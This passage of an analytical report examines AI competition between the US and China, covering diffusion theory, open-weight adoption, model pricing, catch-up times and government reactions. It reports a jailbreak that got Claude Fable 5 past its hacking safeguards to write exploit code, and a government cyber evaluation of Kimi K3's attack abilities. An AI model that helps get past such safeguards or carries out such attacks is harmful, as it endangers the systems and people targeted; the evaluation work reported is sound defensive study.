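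In a review of the book, David Kang argues that Japan, another of Ding's cases, failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s mainly because it had far fewer people, and that China does not have this problem. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, while China's is now at about 65%. Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, raises an objection that is harder to answer. If a technology takes decades to raise productivity, nobody can tell in time which country is winning, so the theory is mostly useful in hindsight.

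The long delay is also the weakest point of the comparison with AI, because electricity did not invent better versions of itself, as AI might. If the forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 are right, the leader could be far ahead before most firms anywhere have reorganised their work around today's models. Those firms would be slow to adopt the leader's newest model too, unless AI could do most of the reorganising itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a similar doubt when they ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly.

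### Horowitz on aircraft carriers

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz makes a related argument that adopting a major military innovation takes both money and the ability to change how armed forces recruit, train and fight. Expensive innovations tend to favour rich countries, while those that require a lot of reorganisation can hurt the countries that were best at the old way of fighting.

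His best-known example is the story of the aircraft carrier, which he retells in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was also the world's best navy at using battleships, so it saw the carrier as a way to launch aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* likewise argues that Britain lost its early lead because it failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine.

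Horowitz thinks AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a particular weapon. If the most useful military AI comes from commercial products, it should spread quickly, and being first will bring little advantage. He allows for two exceptions. Systems from secret defence research are harder to copy, and if powerful AI needs more compute than most countries can afford, rich countries will get further ahead. The most capable models of 2026 fit the second exception quite well. Ding, too, told the Senate that being first may matter more for military power than for economic growth.

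Neither the American nor the Chinese military publishes enough to show how widely its units use AI. One early American programme, Project Maven, developed software to analyse drone video, but in 2018 Horowitz knew of no use of AI that had changed how any military fights. China's 2017 national AI plan called for military applications alongside those in factories and hospitals. In November 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz still describes militaries as often conservative about new capabilities. He expects them to trust AI too much at first, while it is overhyped, and perhaps too little once it is reliable. If so, access to a model six months newer will make little difference to most units for some time.

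### Downloads and copies

Chinese developers are clearly ahead in open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that in August 2025 Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By the end of that year, developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from any Western model family.

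Downloads are a crude measure of use. One download may serve a million customers or sit unused on a student's laptop. The most downloaded models are also not the most capable. In late 2025, the model with the most downloads was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had adapted from a version of Qwen.

American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen, and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz guessed that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That seems too high for start-ups in general, since many pay to use Claude or GPT instead. It may be closer to the truth for those that build on open models.

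Ding's argument is about which country's economy uses the technology, not which country made it, so this popularity does not show that China is winning by his standard. When Airbnb saves money with Qwen, the American economy gets the productivity gain. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, draws a similar lesson from Ding's book, that no single country can monopolise a technology like AI. China does benefit from foreign users, including through influence over technical standards and some revenue. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. But free downloads spread the economic benefit to anyone who can use them.

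### Use by Chinese firms

The evidence about firms inside China is more relevant, but there is less of it. In August 2025 the government's "AI+ Initiative" made wide adoption the main aim of its AI policy, and the state subsidises companies' use of models. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI that inspects products through high-definition cameras cut equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. That saving is modest, but it didn't require a frontier model, and similar savings could add up across China's many factories.

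Luong thinks such uses will also give China an advantage in data. A factory that uses AI collects data from its machines, the data improve the model, and the better model is useful in more factories. Export controls would do little to stop this because small models need few advanced chips. The argument is plausible for inspection and robotics but much less so for the best general models, since pictures of faulty parts won't help a model learn to write software. The data are also hard to combine. Tang Jie of Z.ai complained in 2025 that China's good data were "fragmented and scattered".

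A government can also build more than its companies use. Data centres in some of the provinces that offered them cheap electricity were running at only 20–30% of capacity in 2025. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* attributes slow adoption partly to regulation and a shortage of skilled people, which cheap models do not fix.

### Traffic and spending on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, publishes the most detailed figures on traffic. In the week ending 22 November 2026, six of its nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models had then led for 30 weeks in a row. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

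The comparison leaves out 80 trillion tokens that went to models below the top nine. But the six Chinese models alone had 53% of all the traffic that week, so Chinese models led on the site even if all the omitted tokens went to American ones.

Token counts exaggerate it, however, because one programmer's agent can use more tokens than dozens of people asking questions. Most tokens now come from AI agents, which resend their earlier instructions and files to the model at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that the average request from an agent in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests.

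Spending gives a very different picture. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, up from 31% a year earlier, and seven Chinese developers supplied 83% of open-weight use, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Yet closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. If closed models had 22% of the tokens and 74% of the spending, their average price per token was

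(74 / 22) / (26 / 78) ≈ 10

times that of open-weight models. Part of the difference comes from the kind of work, because agents mostly re-read old text, which is cheap to process. Even so, customers who could switch to a cheaper model with little effort often chose to pay several times as much. In software implementation, the category with the most spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the money and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%, as 陈 (2026) reports in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

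The site is also a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global notes that the site's figures exclude developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. The first three account for a great deal of American use, including nearly all of ChatGPT's, and the last accounts for some Chinese use. Z.ai, for example, earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on its customers' own computers, and its job advertisements list government bodies and state-owned companies as target clients.

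### Whether Chinese models are still cheaper

In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kimi cost a quarter as much per token. A lower price per token doesn't always make a job cheaper, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish it.

CAISI avoided this problem in its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by comparing the full cost of tasks that two models both solved. It chose GPT-5.4 mini as the other model because it was the only American one that was neither much worse on public tests nor much more expensive per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This advantage is real but much smaller than people usually describe, because OpenAI's small model was also cheap.

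The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. "Repeated input" is text that the model has recently processed and kept in temporary storage.

| Model | Price from | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | April 2026 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on OpenRouter | 26 November 2026 | 0.89 | – | 1.55 |
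| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | September 2026 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | September 2026 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |

The prices help explain why CAISI's results varied. Repeated input cost a fifth as much with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with GPT-5.4 mini, so DeepSeek was the better buy for an agent that re-reads the same files a hundred times. But it cost more than twice as much for reading one long document and writing a short answer.

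The price advantage lasted through the autumn and grew against the same American model. V4.1 Flash scored higher than V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index at about a quarter of the price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Its output cost 13% of GPT-5.4 mini's April price, or 27% at peak times, based on the prices in Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026). An analyst at the research firm Gartner told 陈 that American developers are also working to cut their costs. The gap with their newest small models may therefore be narrower.

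Prices were also unstable. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded a fivefold rise in the input price of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter between 24 and 26 November, which only brought it back to DeepSeek's launch price. Prices probably swing because many companies host the same open-weight model and keep undercutting each other. This competition also protects users from China's chip shortage, because an American company can host DeepSeek's published models on American chips if DeepSeek runs short of computing power. The shortage could still delay DeepSeek's next model.

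### Offensive cyber skill

Hacking is the best counterexample to this view, because a security flaw is most useful before anyone has repaired it. With the best model, a defender can find and fix flaws that nobody else can find yet, and an attacker can exploit them. Someone who gets an equally good model six months later will find many of those flaws already repaired.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In the other test, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

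| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, most severe outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, whole attack completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

In the most severe outcome, the attacker can take control of the target. The strongest models achieved this on about half the tasks and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 was only a few points behind the American leaders on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, so models that are close in general ability can be very far apart in one dangerous skill. Zero successes out of 41 is unlikely to be bad luck. If Kimi K3's true success rate on such tasks were above 7%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time.

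The network result is less reassuring for defenders. One success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. But if the rate is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and Moonshot cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways, since nobody was defending it and setting off alarms had no consequences.

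The results are preliminary, and the institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host Kimi K3. As in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their safeguards off.

### Which uses need the best model

A cheap, slightly older model is enough for jobs with a fixed standard that it already meets, such as inspecting parts, answering customers, captioning videos and translating routine documents. An inspection camera spots faults just as well after a competitor releases a better model. Most of the economic gains Ding has in mind probably come from jobs like these, where China's lag matters less than how many Chinese firms learn to use the models it has. The same is true of much of the daily work of armed forces, such as maintenance, supply and paperwork.

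First place matters when an older model can't do the job, as with long and difficult programming tasks. This is probably why OpenRouter's customers still spend so much on Claude. That advantage is temporary, because the follower's next model may be good enough. First place also matters when a model's value depends on what rivals have, as in cyber attack and defence against a capable opponent, or in automated AI research if it speeds up as much as some forecasters expect. In these fields, a country that gets the same model six months later may benefit less, because its rival will have used the time to repair its own systems, break into others or build something better.

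## Whether a breakthrough stays with the developer that makes it

Suppose a newcomer has one unit of compute and the leader has ten. The newcomer finds a method that makes compute 20 times as effective, and for a while nobody else knows it.

| Effective compute | Newcomer | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 10 |
| While only the newcomer has the method | 20 | 10 |
| After the leader copies it | 20 | 200 |

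In this table, the newcomer's effective compute rises from a tenth of the leader's to twice the leader's, then falls back to a tenth. People who expect a newcomer to overturn the ranking and people who expect compute to decide it could both accept these figures. They disagree about how long the newcomer would be the only developer with the method.

The previous leader could catch up with even a crude copy of the breakthrough that only doubled the effectiveness of its compute. Ordinary progress would also close the gap. If the previous leader's effective compute grows about tenfold a year, it doubles in 3.6 months, so a newcomer that made no further progress would lose first place in that time even if nobody copied its breakthrough.

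A leader that makes the same discovery risks much less. It has 200 units to the newcomer's one, and still has ten times as many after the newcomer copies the discovery.

A newcomer's lead could last longer if the newcomer keeps its method secret, or if the method is hard to copy even for people who know about it. Success might also bring the newcomer enough money and chips to match the established leader. Or the advantage might compound, as it could with automated AI research, so that the newcomer makes its next discovery before the established leader has copied the last one.

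### What a better method does once everyone has it

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out what happens when efficiency improves for all developers at once. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts the money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either way, a given performance costs less than before, which they call the *access effect*. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the *performance effect*.

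The access effect can be large. Training a program to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost.

The richest developers get the performance effect at the same time. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual who all want some new capability. As efficiency improves, the investor reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the other two are well past it, so the ranking hasn't changed even though all three now have the capability.

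This argument assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once, which a secret breakthrough prevents. It therefore applies only after the leader has copied the newcomer, and leaves open how long that takes. When Pilz and colleagues relax the assumption, they expect unequal access to help the leaders, who employ many of the best researchers and publish less than they used to. For example, OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

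They also discuss cases in which the leader's advantage disappears or stops mattering. A voice-control system that has to recognise a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words more accurately, so smaller developers eventually catch up. A newcomer can't lead for long in such a field either, because there is nothing left to improve.

An early leader may also keep its customers after its rivals catch up, because switching is a nuisance or its size lets it charge less. This could help a newcomer that was ahead for only a few months, but it probably helps Google more, since Google can build its models into a search engine and office software that people already use.

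### Methods that work best at large scale

The opening example assumes the new method helps the newcomer and the leader equally. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find out which methods were responsible.

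Researchers took a small transformer, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Together, the components made training less than 10 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100 times, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

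Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A change in how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data also helped mainly in large runs. These two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

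A newcomer that discovers a method of this kind may end up further behind the leader. Suppose the newcomer starts with 1 unit of effective compute and the leader with 10, and the method multiplies effective compute by 20 at the newcomer's scale and by 40 at the leader's. Once the leader copies the method, the newcomer has 20 units and the leader has 400, so the newcomer has gone from a tenth of the leader's effective compute to a twentieth.

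*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better method raises capability only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. A newcomer short of chips would then gain nothing from its own discovery until it bought more.

There is good evidence that progress so far has favoured large scale, but that paper is wrong to treat it as conclusive. The biggest model in the MIT experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and a better-tuned LSTM might have done better. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which produced the biggest jump of recent years. DeepSeek got R1 close to o1 with about a tenth of the training compute, so at least one very valuable method worked for a small developer. A newcomer may have better prospects with a discovery in post-training than with a new design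 for pretraining.

### When a follower gives up

Economists have studied races like this since the 1980s. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a company that has fallen behind should give up.

In their simplest model, two equally able companies race for a patent, and a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience. The patent is worth enough to repay the research costs of one company, but not of two that both keep going to the end. If one company starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately. Both can see that the early starter will be the first to have enough experience to make competing worthwhile, and that the later starter will then have to quit. The later starter might win by luck if it stayed in, but it can never become the favourite, so it has no reason to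 spend anything now.

Companies that are behind stay in the race if they have a way to get ahead before the end. Research that has stages gives them one, because a less experienced company may be lucky, finish the first stage early and become the favourite for the second.

The other way is to make progress that the leader can't see. Suppose that in each period a company can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and only afterwards learns what its rival did. A company one step behind can then catch up by taking two steps while the leader takes one, but a company two or more steps behind gives up.

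In a numerical example, the patent is worth 10, a single step costs 1, and a double step costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes a single step and the follower takes a double step, they finish together and each has an even chance of winning the patent, so that chance is worth 5. The leader could prevent a tie by taking a double step, but that would waste money if the follower had already quit. So each has to be unpredictable. The leader takes a single step 60% of the time, which makes the follower's double step break even on average (0.6 × 5 = 3). By a similar calculation, the follower takes a double step 40% of the time. They tie in 24% of races, and the follower wins the patent in half of those, or 12% of all races.

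The theory suggests that secrecy protects a leading AI developer's methods from copying, but also lets a follower gain on the leader without warning. A follower gives up that surprise when it publishes its methods and weights.

The prediction that stragglers quit has not come true in AI. Chinese developers have been months behind for years and have kept going, probably because AI differs from a patent race. There is no finish line, the second-best model still earns money, and followers can learn from the leader's work. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that a company one step behind stays in the race longer when the prize is bigger, and the prize in AI is enormous. Their model would fit AI better if automated AI research turned out to be a contest that one developer wins outright.

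### When a laggard overtakes

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) asked a similar question about countries in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*. Most technical progress consists of small improvements, which come fastest to people who already have the most experience, so the leading country tends to pull further ahead. Occasionally, a very different technology appears, which is worse than the old one at first but has more room to improve. Companies in the leading country stay with the old technology because they pay high wages and are good at using it, while companies in a poorer country have less to lose by switching.

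For example, if wages in the leading country are one and a half times those in the poorer country, the new technology is profitable in the poorer country as soon as it is two-thirds as productive as the leader's old technology. People there gain experience with it, and their country eventually overtakes the leader.

Brezis and colleagues use the Netherlands as their historical example. The Dutch were so successful in shipping, banking and trade that their investors saw little point in cotton spinning in the eighteenth century, while the English did. In the figures they use, Dutch income per person was about 50% higher than British income in 1700 and 12% lower in 1820.

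They give four conditions for overtaking, and AI has mostly met only one of them:

- **The laggard must have much lower wage costs.** Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn less than those at OpenAI, but developers spend heavily on compute, which is more expensive in China.
- **The new technology must look unproductive to people who are good at the old one.** Reasoning models looked better straight away, so the other leaders adopted them quickly.
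- **Experience with the old technology must be of little use.** OpenAI trained reasoning models by adding a stage to existing language models, so earlier experience remained valuable.
- **The new technology must have much more room to improve.** Reasoning models clearly did.

An approach that discarded language models, like the one Yann LeCun is pursuing at AMI Labs, would come closer to meeting all four. The leaders would have good reasons to ignore it at first, and much of their experience might not apply to it.

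The theory has a mixed forecasting record. The 1993 paper suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which didn't happen. The theory also assumes that know-how stays within a country because people pick it up from colleagues and neighbours, but AI methods cross borders more easily.

However, easy copying can also help a follower overtake the leader. In the model in *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015), the lead can pass back and forth between two countries if knowledge crosses borders efficiently enough. A follower that learns quickly from the leader stays close enough for its own discoveries to put it ahead, but the other country can then learn from it too.

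### How long copying has taken

Other developers have copied breakthroughs quickly, and they may be getting faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model on tests typical of each period. The time roughly halved from each period to the next.

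| Original | Copy or rival | Time | How close it came | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold, by academics | 7 months | 80% against 90% on a measure of accuracy | Epoch AI |
| o1 | Anthropic's internal version | About 2 weeks, by word of mouth | Unknown | Epoch AI |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek's R1-0528 | 8.5 months | Level on selected tests | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | Ahead on selected tests | Cloutier and colleagues |
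| GPT-5.2 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 6 months | Ahead on selected tests | Cloutier and colleagues |

The two figures for o1 differ so much because Anthropic's reported two weeks is the time it took to get the method working, while DeepSeek's 8.5 months is the time it took to match the finished product on a set of tests. The two-week figure is hearsay, but it is plausible for a company that already had a strong model and plenty of chips and only had to add a training stage. A new pretraining design would take longer to copy, because the training run alone might last three months.

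Anthropic's two weeks is the figure in the table most relevant to how long a newcomer could stay ahead, but it is also the least certain. In the other cases, a developer with less compute was copying one with more. A leader copying a newcomer would have more staff and chips, so it should be faster. Even the academics who built RoseTTAFold came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 with perhaps half as much compute.

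The claim that copying time halves is weaker than the individual cases because it rests on three periods and the starting model chosen for each. Cloutier and colleagues start the agent period with Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. Starting with GPT-5.2 gives six months, a small drop from 8.5. The six-month figure is fairly solid because CAISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2.

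Matching an old model is also easier than catching the leader. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent period, so they had time to release two or three more after Opus 4.5 before Kimi K2.6 matched it.

These times all start when the original became public. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. A newcomer could gain a similar head start by using a new method privately, but this is harder for start-ups than for leading developers because start-ups need impressive releases to attract customers and investors.

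A developer can keep some advantages after its methods have spread. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around it. Raman and colleagues found that developers on the Arena site keep their own relative strengths even as the competition at the top gets closer. In one of their theoretical examples, two developers have different best subjects. Each gains four times as much as the other from investing in its own best subject, and each does best by specialising. A newcomer might therefore keep a lead in one kind of work long after losing its overall lead.

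### What keeps a method secret and what gives it away

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks no country can keep an AI breakthrough to itself. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is so hard to get. AI chips are on general sale and, in his account, leading developers publish their methods in detail. He concludes that the advantage goes to whoever has the compute and skilled people to use an idea first.

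He is right about much of the field's history, including the transformer and the training methods that DeepSeek published. He is less convincing about today's leading American developers, which reveal much less than they did in 2019. The evidence is also skewed towards ideas that spread, because outsiders cannot count useful methods that a developer has kept secret.

A method that makes training cheaper is probably easier to hide than a new capability. Anyone could see that o1 reasoned at length before answering, so rivals knew what to work on. A company that had cut its training costs to a twentieth could release an ordinary-looking model and say nothing about the savings. Distillation wouldn't expose the method either, because a model's outputs don't reveal how cheaply its developer trained it.

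A developer can stop publishing its methods more easily than it can stop employees from taking them to competitors. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through people changing jobs, since companies had stopped publishing them. Most of the leading American developers are in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people meet and change employers easily, so a method discovered there probably reaches the other American leaders before it reaches China. A method discovered by a Chinese newcomer might reach other Chinese companies first.

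Research on innovation in general suggests that such leaks are real but modest. Epoch AI mentions a finding that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. That benefit is useful but far too small to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

AI secrets can be surprisingly easy to steal. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets to benefit two Chinese companies. In August the judge threw out seven convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. His seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins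 Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If such a theft could succeed at Google, a start-up is unlikely to be safe from a competent intelligence service.

Courts can punish someone for stealing trade secrets, but they can't remove what a rival has already learned from them. The US State Department later imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and he is appealing against the remaining convictions. But stolen documents aren't always useful, because a rival still has to work out which ideas matter and fit them into its own system. The convictions don't show that anyone used Google's documents to build a better model.

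Developers give away the most when they release a model openly. The weights alone don't reveal the data or the training recipe, but many Chinese developers also publish much of the recipe. Within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, outsiders had produced versions that followed instructions, ran on smaller computers or handled images. An open release is one of the quickest ways for a newcomer to become known, but it also gives the discovery to the companies best able to exploit it.

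### When a new order would last

The clearest case of a lasting change came in 2022, when OpenAI overtook Google, which needed about two years to regain the lead. OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret and had Microsoft's backing. DeepSeek, which published R1's method and had few chips, held second place for only five weeks. These two cases are consistent with the arithmetic, but they don't prove a rule.

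A newcomer with a tenth of the leader's compute can't rely on money to protect its advantage. Once the leader has copied the method, the newcomer needs as many chips as the leader to stay level. If the leader's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, the newcomer's must grow 33-fold. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in 2026, which is a lot for a start-up, but OpenAI raised $122 billion in March alone. Export controls would also make it hard for a Chinese newcomer to buy chips with the money it raised.

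The newcomer could instead try to stay ahead with further discoveries, but each time the leader caught up, it would need another advantage of at least tenfold. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the most capable models, the whole field takes about 15 months to make that much progress. At about 2.8-fold a year, the slower rate behind the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023, it takes about 27 months. If the leader copied each discovery within six months, the newcomer would have to make at least 15 months of the whole field's progress by itself every six months.

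A newcomer that starts with half the leader's compute is in a much stronger position, because the same 20-fold method gives it 100 units against the leader's ten. That lead is worth about a year of normal progress, and the leader can no longer erase it with a crude copy of the method. If the leader copies the method perfectly, the newcomer trails by only two to one, a gap that new investment might close. For this reason, Meta and SpaceX are more plausible candidates than Moonshot or Z.ai, although neither Meta nor SpaceX has yet shown that it has such a method.

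A breakthrough by a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would probably change the ranking of developers for between a few weeks and nine months. The change could last longer if the method stayed secret for a year or more and the newcomer kept improving at the leaders' pace, or if the method depended on experience that the leaders lacked. Automated research could also extend the lead, but only if the newcomer had enough chips to run the automated researchers and their experiments.

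## What governments do when a rival's capability jumps

A newcomer with few chips would probably change the ranking of AI developers for only a few weeks to nine months, but governments can react within hours. They can restrict access to the technology, speed up their own developers, spy on the rival, threaten or sabotage it, or negotiate. Choosing well requires knowing how long the advantage will last and what the rival could do with it in that time, and nobody knows either right after a jump.

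In 2026 the American government relied mostly on restricting access, most drastically in a case involving an American developer. This approach works only if a government can still contain the technology and the people it cuts off have no good substitute.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked most requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to find and repair software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned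 of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

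According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order's likely legal basis is the Commerce Department's power to inform a single company by letter that it needs an export licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

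The government gave two reasons. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic had refused.

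Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. It later gave the same tasks to older models. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, wrote the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, the order could not have kept this ability from Chinese intelligence, which could have used a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

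The best argument for the directive is that officials could not know on 12 June how far the jailbreak went. Fable 5 was three days old and shared its underlying model with the strongest hacking system in existence. Officials could reverse a mistaken shutdown, but not a successful attack on a power grid. But the same argument would justify withdrawing almost any new model, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect. Anthropic said this standard would stop nearly all releases by frontier developers.

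### Objections to the directive

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority. Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet and never receive the model, and export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to some remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it. The Harvard Law Review also found it odd that the letter relied on a provision about military intelligence, since the order covered every foreigner in the world.

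Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk and whether the department had skipped a public notice process required by law. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones still in public use, had the same ability.

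The directive was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their strongest models. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, which the directive imposed on one company ten days later.

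Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the directive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Ball found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using Claude. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, and thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

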